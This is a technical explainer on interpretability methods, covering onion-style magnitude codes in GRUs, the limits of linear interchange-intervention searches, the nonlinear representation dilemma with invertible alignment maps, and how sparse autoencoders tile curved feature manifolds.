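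$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the proposed new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gate $z_t$ sets how much of each entry to overwrite.

Each network read between one and nine random symbols from a set of 30, then repeated them in order. While repeating, it received its last output as its next input. The researchers trained networks with six different state sizes on a million sequences, and even the smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake. After the last symbol, the state has to hold the whole sequence, because the network has no other memory. The causal variables are therefore the symbols at each position.

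The first linear search looked for a separate subspace for each position. It jointly learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one position or none, without requiring a fixed $k$. If the base is Q T F R, the source is K B M D, and the swap covers positions 1 and 3, the network should output K T M R. Any wrong symbol counts as a failure. A second search looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. Pairs would suit a network that receives its own output as input, since it could use the symbol it has just produced to retrieve the next one.

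| State size | Repeats the sequence | Linear swap, single symbols | Linear swap, neighbouring pairs | Magnitude-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Large networks store each symbol in its own subspace, and medium-sized networks store each pair of symbols in its own subspace. Searches for both kinds of subspace found almost nothing in the two smallest network sizes.

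The gates gave the clue. In the largest network, different entries of the state closed sharply at different times, and each group of entries froze with one symbol inside. In the network of size 64, all the gates closed together and gradually, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In idealized form,

$$h = e(x_1) + \gamma\,e(x_2) + \gamma^2 e(x_3) + \dots, \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

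where $e(x)$ is the direction for symbol $x$. The direction identifies the symbol, and the magnitude gives its position. The authors call this an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling. The first symbol dominates the state, so the network outputs it. That output comes back as the next input, the network subtracts the symbol from the state, and the second symbol now dominates. The authors also built a toy model that works exactly this way with $\gamma = 0.4$. At any value below 0.5, all the later symbols together weigh less than the current one. All five training runs of the toy model solved the task perfectly.

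A two-symbol example shows why no linear swap can isolate a position in this code. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions, with $\gamma=0.4$. The sequence "a b" is stored as $(1, 0.4)$, "a a" as $(1.4, 0)$ and "b b" as $(0, 1.4)$. We want a swap that changes only the second symbol.

- With base "a b" and source "a a", the activations differ by $0.4\,(a-b)$, and the swap has to copy this difference.
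- With base "b b" and source "a b", they differ by $a-b$, and the swap has to ignore it, because only the first symbol differs.

A linear swap copies the same fraction of $a-b$ in both cases, regardless of the length of $a-b$. Decoding tolerates some error, but the first pair decodes correctly only if that fraction is more than half, and the second only if it is less than a fifth, so no linear swap gets both right.

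The edit that worked replaces the symbol at position $j$ by

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + s_j\odot\big(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}\big), \qquad s_j = g\odot\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b .$$

The vectors $E$ (one per symbol) and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned while the network stays frozen. At size 64, this changed only the intended symbol 87% of the time. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, lowered accuracy to 21%.

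The single-symbol column of the table is not quite a fair comparison, because its swaps replace about half of the positions at once. Swaps of neighbouring pairs change one symbol at a time, as the magnitude-based edit does, so the fair comparison at size 64 is 1% against 87%, which is still a decisive difference.

A second set of GRUs was used to check whether the linear search is too weak for small networks. These GRUs received no feedback while repeating, so they couldn't peel. The search for pairs succeeded on them 95% of the time at size 64, and the search for single symbols succeeded every time at size 128.

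Probes gave similar results. On the original networks of size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, and a small neural network that predicted all positions at once recovered 4%. A probe that subtracts each decoded symbol before reading the next recovered 97%. The generic nonlinear probe also missed the code because it lacked this step-by-step subtraction.

The successful edit has weaknesses too. It adds learned vectors instead of values recorded from a source input. The paper shows that this is equivalent to an interchange intervention if the features are defined by the learned vectors, but then the meaning of a swapped-in value depends on how those vectors were fitted. The edit also works on the large networks, where each position has its own subspace, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence for an onion code is that the edit succeeds where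 a linear search fails, even though that search has been shown to work elsewhere. Each entry of $s_j$ can also decay at its own rate, so a symbol's stored direction may drift from one position to the next, and the term "magnitude" does not capture this.

### Later work on magnitude codes

That drift mattered in another recurrent network of a related type. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) examined an LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. The contribution of each sound shrank with its position, as in the onion code. But the direction for the same sound also changed with position, and the directions for two distant positions were almost perpendicular.

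They therefore tested a "spiral" edit, whose scaling vector shrinks and rotates as the position increases. It turned a real word into a made-up one 72% of the time, against 63% for the onion edit. A DAS-style search with one subspace per position never succeeded, and one with subspaces for neighbouring pairs succeeded 17% of the time. From made-up word to real word, the spiral edit succeeded 93% of the time, the onion edit 90%, the single-position search 10% and the pair search 23%. The evidence for rotation is good but mixed. Adding it to a purely shrinking scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy slightly.

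A rotating code would also explain why network size matters so much. If the angle between positions grew to $90^\circ$ in larger networks, every position would have its own subspace and linear swaps would work. Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network and propose testing this next.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to transformers. Csordás and colleagues suspected that it might, since a large language model also packs many features into a limited residual stream, but they did not test this. An onion representation has to be read in order, which suits repeating a list but not looking up an arbitrary item. For now, the result shows that gradient descent can produce a code that linear searches miss, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in language models.

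### Why a low score is ambiguous

Most failed searches have far less supporting evidence than the GRU experiments. A low linear IIA may mean that the code is nonlinear, that the algorithm or the site is wrong, or that the training failed.

A fairly high but imperfect score can come from testing the wrong algorithm. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o_i$ is true half of the time. DAS searched for the final answer and found an early site with an IIA of about 0.78. To see where the swaps worked, they grouped inputs that could be swapped with one another in both directions. The groups split according to whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true. When it is false, the answer is simply $o_3$, so a site that tracks only $o_3$ can be mistaken for the answer. A site that held exactly $o_3$ would score $26/32$,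 or 0.81, which is close to the observed score and supports this reading. The code was linear, but the hypothesized algorithm was missing the variable "$o_1$ and $o_2$". When they added it, DAS found it almost perfectly at another site.

Sometimes no single algorithm fits every input. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a second logic task, where no single hypothesis was perfectly accurate on more than about half of the inputs. Splitting the inputs between two hypotheses raised that share to 75%, using the same linear subspaces.

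A linear method can miss a variable when the test site is only slightly wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting month almost perfectly just before the feed-forward step of layer 18. Immediately after that step, IIA was about 80 points lower, because the network had begun to combine the month with the offset. Testing only the layer's output would have missed the linear variable.

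Training failures are harder to rule out, since gradient descent can settle on a poor subspace. Geiger and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the best of three random starts, and Feucht and colleagues by starting from the directions in which the activations vary most. Feucht and colleagues' searches for the two numbers in ordinary addition still reached only 62% and 64%, while the search for the sum reached 97%. They had stopped at $k=16$ and tuned the training settings on the weekday task. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the numbers from 1 to 100 need more dimensions than the twelve months do, need different training settings, or are encoded in a way that no subspace isolates.

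Even the choice of test pairs can lower a score. The score for Momeni and colleagues' spiral edit rose from 72% to 87% when they left out target words containing three-sound sequences that never occur in the training words.

The GRU result is convincing because the experiment ruled out these alternatives one at a time. The sequence could only be stored in the state, so the search was at the right site. The network had to encode every symbol, and the experiment tested pairs as well as single symbols. The same search worked on networks of the same size that stored the sequence differently. Finally, a specific nonlinear edit succeeded.

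That last step is the hardest to reproduce because it required a good guess about the shape of the code. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues had already suggested a more general method, replacing the rotation with an invertible neural network that could learn the shape. They expected such maps to be hard to train and probably unnecessary. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examined nonlinear maps of this kind and found that the main problem is that they succeed too easily.

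## How is a nonlinear map trained with interchange interventions, and what does its success prove?

Replacing the DAS rotation with an invertible neural network lets the map bend and stretch the activation space before the swap, so it can isolate variables that no flat subspace can. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues found that this extra freedom let some maps reach an IIA of 100% even on untrained language models with random weights.

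### An invertible network in place of the rotation

An alignment map $\varphi$ is an invertible featurizer whose output has the same dimension as the activation. The experimenter decides in advance which coordinates of the output belong to the variable. The swap takes those coordinates from $\varphi(h_{\text{source}})$ and the rest from $\varphi(h_{\text{base}})$, and $\varphi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an activation. Training works as it does in DAS, except that gradient descent adjusts $\varphi$ instead of a rotation.

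The map needs an exact inverse, which most neural networks lack. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network (RevNet), a 2017 design that has one by construction. Each block of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small ordinary networks. Subtracting the same terms in the opposite order undoes the block:

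$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2).$$

The first subtraction uses only $y_1$ and $y_2$ to recover $x_2$, which the second subtraction then uses. The inverse only evaluates $F$ and $G$ forwards, so neither has to be invertible. Inverting a RevNet with several blocks starts with the last block and works backwards.

For example, suppose a two-neuron layer stores the variables $v$ and $w$ as $h = (v + w^2,\; w)$. A block with $F(x_2) = -x_2^2$ and $G = 0$ maps this to $(v, w)$. Suppose the base has $v=1$ and $w=2$, giving the activation $(5,2)$, and the source has $v=3$ and $w=1$, giving $(4,1)$. Swapping the first coordinate after the map gives $(3,2)$, and the inverse turns this into $(3+4,\,2) = (7,2)$, the correct activation for $v=3$ and $w=2$. Swapping the first neuron directly gives $(4,2)$, which corresponds to $v=0$. No linear swap works for every pair, because copying $v$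 from the source means copying the whole first neuron, which replaces the base's $w^2$ with the source's.

Because $\varphi$ is invertible, $\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(h)) = h$, so the map doesn't change the network's behaviour when nothing is swapped. A separately trained encoder and decoder wouldn't guarantee this, because the decoder could write a better answer into the activation on every run. An invertible map also can't discard information, so it has no reconstruction error, unlike a sparse autoencoder.

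However, invertibility does not control where a swapped activation ends up. After a swap, some coordinates come from one input and the rest from another, and often no real input produces that combination. Training can then shape $\varphi^{-1}$ to map the combination to an activation from which the later layers produce the desired answer.

### A map that computes the answer

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that is small enough to show this problem in full. The circuit takes four bits and outputs 1 if the first pair matches and the second pair matches, or if neither does. Write $[\,\cdot\,]$ for 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. The natural algorithm is

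$$B_1 = [a_1 = a_2], \qquad B_2 = [a_3 = a_4], \qquad \text{output} = [B_1 = B_2].$$

The circuit instead has one unit, $D_1 = [a_1 = a_2]$, and another, $D_2$, that computes the whole answer directly from the four bits. The output is a copy of $D_2$, and nothing takes $D_1$ as input.

The map $\varphi(D_1, D_2) = (D_1,\; [D_1 = D_2])$ is invertible, and on every input its two coordinates equal $B_1$ and $B_2$. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so the coordinates are $(1,1)$, and the first pair doesn't match in the source. Swapping $B_1$ gives $(0,1)$. Applying the inverse gives $D_1 = 0$, and since $[0 = D_2]$ must equal 1, $D_2 = 0$ too. The circuit copies $D_2$ to the output, so it outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts.

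The same calculation succeeds for all 256 pairs of base and source, so IIA is 100% for a variable that the circuit never uses. Overwriting $D_1$ without the map has no effect on the output. With the map, $\varphi^{-1}$ computes the new answer and writes it into $D_2$, and the circuit only copies it.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that maps of this kind exist very generally. Their Theorem 1 covers any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

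1. The set of possible inputs is countable.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer (input-injectivity).
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation makes the network choose that output without a tie (strict output-surjectivity).
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
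5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the same task as the network has some alignment map that makes it a causal abstraction of the network for every intervention whose values come from real inputs. The algorithm must solve the same task because it and the network have to agree when there is no intervention.

The digit task shows how the proof works. Its 1,000 inputs produce 1,000 different activations at the chosen layer.

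1. Let $\varphi$ give each of these activations a code in which every single coordinate is enough to identify the input. A countable set of activations leaves plenty of room for this among the real numbers.
2. Assign one coordinate to $S = (a+b) \bmod 10$. This coordinate identifies the source input, which determines $S$.
3. Swap that coordinate from the source $(4,5,6)$ into the base $(1,2,3)$. The result is a mixed code, with one coordinate that points to $(4,5,6)$ and others that point to $(1,2,3)$. No real input has this code, so the value of $\varphi^{-1}$ there is still open.
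4. The algorithm predicts an output of 2. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 2, and because the network is continuous, so does a whole region around that activation. Choose an unused point in this region as the value of $\varphi^{-1}$.
5. Do the same for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs, then extend $\varphi$ to the rest of the activation space.

For algorithms with several variables, the proof works through the network layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier variables.

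The finished map is a lookup table. Changing the entries in step 4 is enough to "confirm" the rival hypothesis that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first. The addition happens when the entries are chosen, and the network only has to turn an activation into an output.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The first four assumptions are mild. Texts and digital images are countable. The equality task in some of the experiments has real-valued inputs, which are uncountable, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them. Large networks easily have the required depth and width. Some language models can't produce every token in their vocabulary as the top choice, which breaks the third assumption, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

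Input-injectivity takes more argument, because a ReLU or a narrow layer can merge different inputs. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different activations with probability 1, if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. The proof covers a layer's activations at all tokens together. The paper only conjectures that the same holds for a single token, where many interchange interventions take place.

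The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. But the proof uses this assumption only for runs that leave the activation unchanged, where $\varphi$ cancels out and the network must produce the right output without its help. IIA measures accuracy on swaps, and in the construction every swap between two different inputs produces a mixed code that $\varphi^{-1}$ can map anywhere. A network that fails the task could therefore still have an IIA near 100%, even though the algorithm is not an abstraction of it.

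A more serious limit is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that gradient descent can find it or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. The construction requires knowing every input in advance, and the paper describes it as extreme overfitting. Experiments are needed to test whether maps trained in practice behave like this.

### The equality task

Sutter and colleagues first used Geiger and colleagues' equality task, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99% accuracy, then tested three algorithms with three types of map. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

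| Hypothesized algorithm | Single neurons | Rotation | RevNet with 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute both equality relations, then compare them | Generally the lowest IIA | Falls substantially in the third layer | Near the maximum in every layer |
| Compute the left relation, then the answer | Generally the lowest IIA | Falls substantially in the third layer | Near the maximum in every layer |
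| Copy the first object, then compute the answer | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

The rotation's scores suggest where in the network the equality relations are easy to manipulate, but the RevNet's scores don't, because they are high everywhere.

The RevNet also did well on networks that had never been trained. At the first layer, with half of the coordinates assigned to each variable, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test inputs were new random vectors, so the map can't have memorized them.

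According to the theorem, a perfect map also exists for the "first object" algorithm (third row of the table), but the trained maps failed even on their training data, where IIA never exceeded 55%. When the researchers reduced the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the same type of RevNet reached over 99% on that set. This suggests that the perfect map exists but is too complicated for a RevNet of this size.

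They then checked whether the trained network still gave different inputs different activations. They found no two identical activations among 1.28 million random inputs, and got the same result with ten random seeds. But some of the differences had become very small. In the third layer, the closest activations from inputs that agreed on both equality relations were about 0.0003 apart. For inputs that disagreed on a relation, the smallest distance was about 0.015, or 45 times larger. The corresponding ratio in the raw inputs was about two.

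So the activation still encodes the objects' identities, but a RevNet would have to magnify tiny differences to use those identities. Earlier in training, the maps had partly aligned the "first object" algorithm, especially in the third layer. Their later failure shows that a nonlinear map of limited size can't fit every algorithm to every network.

### Networks with a known algorithm

A fairer test uses a network whose algorithm the experimenters know. Sutter and colleagues created such networks for a task with three pairs of objects. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be true if the first, second and third pair match. The correct answer can be written in two ways:

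$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) \;=\; q \wedge (p \vee r).$$

The first form suggests an algorithm with the variables $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$, and the second one with the variables $q$ and $p \vee r$. The researchers trained a separate network to follow each algorithm, using interchange interventions to make chosen neurons in the second layer carry its variables. They then froze each network and searched that layer for both algorithms.

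| Variables the network learned to carry | Variables tested | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p\wedge q$ and $q\wedge r$ | The same | Perfect | Near perfect |
| $p\wedge q$ and $q\wedge r$ | $q$ and $p\vee r$ | About 75% | Near perfect |
| $q$ and $p\vee r$ | The same | Perfect | Perfect |
| $q$ and $p\vee r$ | $p\wedge q$ and $q\wedge r$ | About 65% | Perfect |

The rotation's results pointed to the right algorithm both times, while the RevNet's results barely distinguished the two. In the second row, the network's two trained variables are not enough to support the other algorithm, because $q$ may be either true or false when both are false. The RevNet must have used other traces of the inputs in the layer and combined them itself.

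This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on random weights. Many researchers want to know which of two plausible algorithms a trained network uses, but few would look for an algorithm in an untrained one.

### Language models with random weights

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the indirect object task, a short text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then one of them gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient.

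The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. In an ABAB sentence, Juana and Kristi are mentioned and then Juana gives something to Kristi, so the answer is the second name. In an ABBA sentence, Kristi gives something to Juana, so the answer is the first name. Copying the variable's value from an ABAB source into an ABBA base about Juana and Kristi should therefore change the answer from Juana to Kristi.

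Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task. With random weights, all four sizes reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their random versions, possibly because late in training their activations concentrate in a few directions and become harder for the map to separate.

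The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet got near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one, so its score doesn't show when the model learned the task. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. The rotation came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

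These maps did not always train smoothly. On the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss was flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of the map's training, then dropped suddenly. The researchers also repeated the 410-million-parameter experiment with five other training seeds. One of those models never learned the task. For another, they found no good alignment even with a complex map, which they put down to poor training of the map.

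In all these tests, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When the researchers gave the two sets different names, even a complex map's IIA on random weights dropped to a low level. On the trained 410-million-parameter model, the RevNet still reached 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. A likely explanation is that a random model has no connection between reading a name and producing it, so the map has to learn that connection separately for each name, while the trained model already has it for new names.

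The 100% score on random weights is therefore partly a result of how the researchers split the data. It still shows that a model can score 100% on a standard IIA test with held-out sentences even if it can't do the task.

### How complex may the map be?

A very flexible map can compute the algorithm itself, while a very rigid one may miss a variable that the network does represent. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma and point out that interpretability researchers faced it earlier with probes, which could also be flexible enough to do the computation themselves. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem, but an intervention that includes a trained map again raises the question of how complex the map should be allowed to be.

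Researchers who worked on probes never agreed on an answer, but several of their proposals carry over to alignment maps. One is to report accuracy across a range of complexities instead of for a single probe. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this would show that the smallest map with a perfect score shrinks as the model learns the task. The authors' intuition is that this favours a linear encoding, but they say they can't justify it formally. The rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

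Their three-pair task shows that such curves can be hard to interpret. In a network with ordinary training, the rotation's IIA for the variables $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$ rose in the last two layers and then fell, while RevNets stayed near 100%. The authors suggest that the network may have started with a simple encoding and later moved to a nonlinear one. Ideally, a RevNet would settle this, but a score that stays near 100% throughout fits other explanations equally well.

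Another proposal limits the map by its description length, the number of bits needed to write down the map and then correct its errors:

$$\text{bits}(\varphi) \;+\; \sum_{(b,s)} -\log_2 p_\varphi\big(y_{b,s}\big).$$

Here $p_\varphi(y_{b,s})$ is the probability that the patched network assigns to the predicted output. On the digit task, listing the outputs for all million pairs without any map takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits per pair, or about 3.3 million bits. A lookup table removes the errors but needs an entry for almost every pair, so it saves almost no bits. A rotation with 3,000 parameters of 32 bits each takes less than 100,000 bits, and if it predicts the outputs equally well, it saves nearly all of the 3.3 million bits.

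A low description length rules out a lookup table, but not a map that reads $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the activation and computes the sum itself, because such a map can be quite short. Any algorithm simple enough to be an attractive hypothesis is also fairly simple for a map to compute, so a low description length needs to be compared, for example, with the result of the same search on an untrained network. Probe researchers have a related control that measures how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels. Sutter and colleagues note that a 2024 study already applied this control to causal interventions.

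### Prediction on new inputs

In their reply to the theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard treat it as a new version of an old philosophical argument. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation, because one can always invent a mapping from the object's states to the computation's. Later philosophers hoped to block the argument by requiring the right causal structure. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

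In their reply, they accept the result and say that the network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets an experimenter control the network as the algorithm describes and change one variable while keeping the others. But the map may lack explanatory value. People usually want an explanation to predict behaviour they haven't yet observed, on new inputs or after further training, and a map that has little to do with the network's own workings is unlikely to do that.

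The Pythia test with new names supports this view, because it distinguished the trained model from the random one when the ordinary test did not. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a study in which causal variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would handle variations of a task. One task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variation gives the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

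Their claim that the theorem's maps are strikingly difficult to find is less convincing. It fits the "first object" algorithm, but RevNets learned such maps for the names task on random models without that difficulty.

New samples of the same kind are a weak test of the map. The random equality networks scored above 80% on vectors that the map had never seen, and the "wrong" algorithm in the three-pair task also did well on new samples. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why their maps generalize so well. Names that never occur in training are a better test, but success on them shows only that the trained model contributes something the random model lacks. It doesn't show which of two algorithms the trained model follows.

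### Stating the encoding in advance

Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the map to linear functions when there is good reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise examining the trade-off between accuracy and complexity case by case. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, which gives some support for starting with linear maps.

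A third option, between a rotation and an unrestricted network, is to specify the shape of the encoding before the search. The polar map from activations to length and angle has no trainable parameters, so it cannot store an algorithm's answers. The edit for onion codes in GRUs has some learned parameters, but its formula allows each symbol's contribution to change with position only in a specific way. Success with such a map is evidence that the encoding has the specified shape, but someone has to guess that shape first.

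One could also use a stricter definition of abstraction, such as the one Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. Under their definition, each mechanism of the algorithm must correspond to a specific part of the network's computation, so matching the results of interventions is not enough. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard. Anyone who applies it to the coordinates of an alignment map still has to decide which maps to allow.

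Nonlinear featurizers have not yet shown a clear advantage in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a contest in which one team entered two methods for finding causal variables, one with a nonlinear featurizer and one with an orthogonal projection, which is linear. Both did better than DAS and scored about the same, so the improvement probably came from something other than nonlinearity. The organisers asked for controls to make sure that a featurizer doesn't learn the variable by itself. The hidden test set for the indirect object task already helps with this, because it contains names that don't occur in the public training and test sets. Other parts of the contest's data, such as the multiple-choice task with its 110 training examples, are more exposed to overfitting.

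Another safeguard is to learn the coordinates without using the algorithm's answers. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) does this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that divides the activation space into regions and gives each region its own local directions. The method fits this model to activations alone, then uses interchange interventions to select the few components that carry the variable. Selection can still overfit, but it has far less freedom than training a whole map. On two tasks from the *MIB* benchmark, the method consistently did better than other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones. Searches with sparse autoencoders also learn features from activations first and use interventions only to select among them.

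## What does an ordinary sparse autoencoder do with a curved variable?

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes along one fixed direction, so the SAE has to divide a curved variable among several latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues worked out the forms this division can take, then examined trained SAEs and found that they use many more latents than are needed to represent the curve.

### Three ways to cover a circle

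Suppose a network stores the running sum $S$ from the digit task on a circle, as $\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v$ with $\theta = 2\pi S/10$. The ten values are then $36^\circ$ apart.

In compact capture, a few latents act as coordinates for the whole circle. Latents can't be negative, so a natural choice is four of them, pointing along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$. For $S=1$, the latent along $u$ has the value 0.81, the one along $v$ has 0.59, and the other two are off. None of the four stands for a particular sum; the latent along $u$, for example, fires for 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2, most strongly for 0.

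Shattering, also described as tiling the manifold, gives each region of the circle its own latent. Here that could mean ten latents, one pointing at each value, with only one active at a time. Someone inspecting them would find ten separate detectors (such as "the sum is 3") and might never notice that they lie on a circle.

Dilution lies between the other two arrangements. The SAE might use twenty latents, each firing for three or four neighbouring values, with several active at once. Every region then has more latents than it needs, yet no small fixed group can reconstruct the whole circle. All three arrangements can reconstruct the activations well, so you can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one an SAE has learned.

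### When capture is guaranteed

Suppose a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions. An SAE captures it at precision $\varepsilon$ if some fixed group $G$ of $k$ latents can rebuild every point without help from the others:

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i\in G} f_i\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M},$$

where the SAE's bias has already absorbed any constant offset. Bhalla and colleagues proved a condition under which this must happen. Let $\mu$ be the largest value of $|d_i\cdot d_j|$ for any two decoder directions of length 1. If $k$ of the directions span the manifold's subspace exactly, and

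$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1},$$

then an SAE that reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\eta$ also captures it, at a precision proportional to $\eta$. The proof shows that latents outside $G$ can contribute only a small amount, of order $\eta/\big(1-(2k-1)\mu\big)$. This bound becomes useless as $\mu$ approaches the limit.

The theorem assumes that the right $k$ directions are already in the dictionary, and it replaces the SAE's encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks the direction that best explains what is left of the activation. The incoherence condition is also strict. For a circle, $k=2$ and $\mu$ must be below $1/3$, so the lines along any two decoder directions must be at least $70.5^\circ$ apart. Any three lines through the centre of a plane include two that meet at $60^\circ$ or less, so the dictionary can have at most two directions in the circle's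 plane. The condition therefore rules out tiling within that plane by assumption.

An ordinary SAE needs at least three directions to represent a circle centred on the origin, because its latents can't be negative and two directions would cover only the wedge between them. Matching pursuit can use negative amounts of a direction, so two are enough. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary of linear directions can represent a curved variable compactly, but not that training will produce such a dictionary.

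### Why training tends to add latents

A limit on how many latents may fire at once pushes an SAE towards tiling. If only one may fire at each point of a circle, $N$ evenly spaced latents leave an error of up to $\sin(180^\circ/N)$ times the radius. Keeping the error below 5% of the radius requires 63 latents, and keeping it below 1% requires 315. If two may fire at once, four latents can reconstruct the circle exactly.

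Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version. Take a feature that fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $k$ dimensions, and let at most $q<k$ latents fire for it. The number of latents needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is then at least

$$C\,\Big(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{(k-q)/q},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active latent, the exponent is 1 for a circle and 2 for an ordinary sphere. The bound doesn't apply to a thin curve such as a helix, which fills no part of a sphere.

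The sparsity penalty favours extra latents even when enough latents can fire to rebuild the feature without them. To rebuild the point at $45^\circ$ on a circle of radius 1, the latents along $u$ and $v$ each need a value of 0.71, which gives a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. A single latent in that point's direction needs a value of 1, which gives a penalty of only $\lambda$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the dictionary starts as a perpendicular basis for the feature's subspace, adding any other direction in that subspace lowers the average loss, provided that $\lambda$ is not too large.

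*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to unlimited latents. Whenever an activation uses two latents, adding a third latent aligned with that activation would lower the loss. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for every ray of data, meaning every direction in which activations lie as seen from the SAE's bias. Splitting stops only when the remaining errors are too small, relative to $\lambda$, to justify another latent.

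Both results assume the best possible code for each activation. A real encoder computes the code in one step, from a weighted sum and a threshold, and this can prevent tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle of fixed size and found that the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, up to several dozen. When they trained SAEs on spheres of various dimensions and let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, the number compact capture needs.

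The threshold is a likely reason, because it makes the range of angles a latent covers depend on intensity. Suppose a latent fires when $r\cos\phi > 0.9$, where $r$ is the point's distance from the origin (its intensity) and $\phi$ is its angle from the latent's direction. The latent covers $26^\circ$ on either side at $r=1$ and $63^\circ$ at $r=2$, and it never fires at $r=0.5$.

The arguments about the sparsity penalty don't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi tested these on artificial activations with known subspaces, counting the latents that made up 90% of the SAE's contribution to each subspace. For 16-dimensional features, the count was 32 when 64 latents could fire per activation, again about two per dimension. When only 32 could fire, the count rose to 647 and reconstruction got worse, so a tight limit can fragment large features. Four-dimensional features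 stayed intact, with a count near 8 at both limits.

### Known manifolds, then Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 in total, placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same average size. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from a few manifolds (four in the test data), plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such activations, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to fire.

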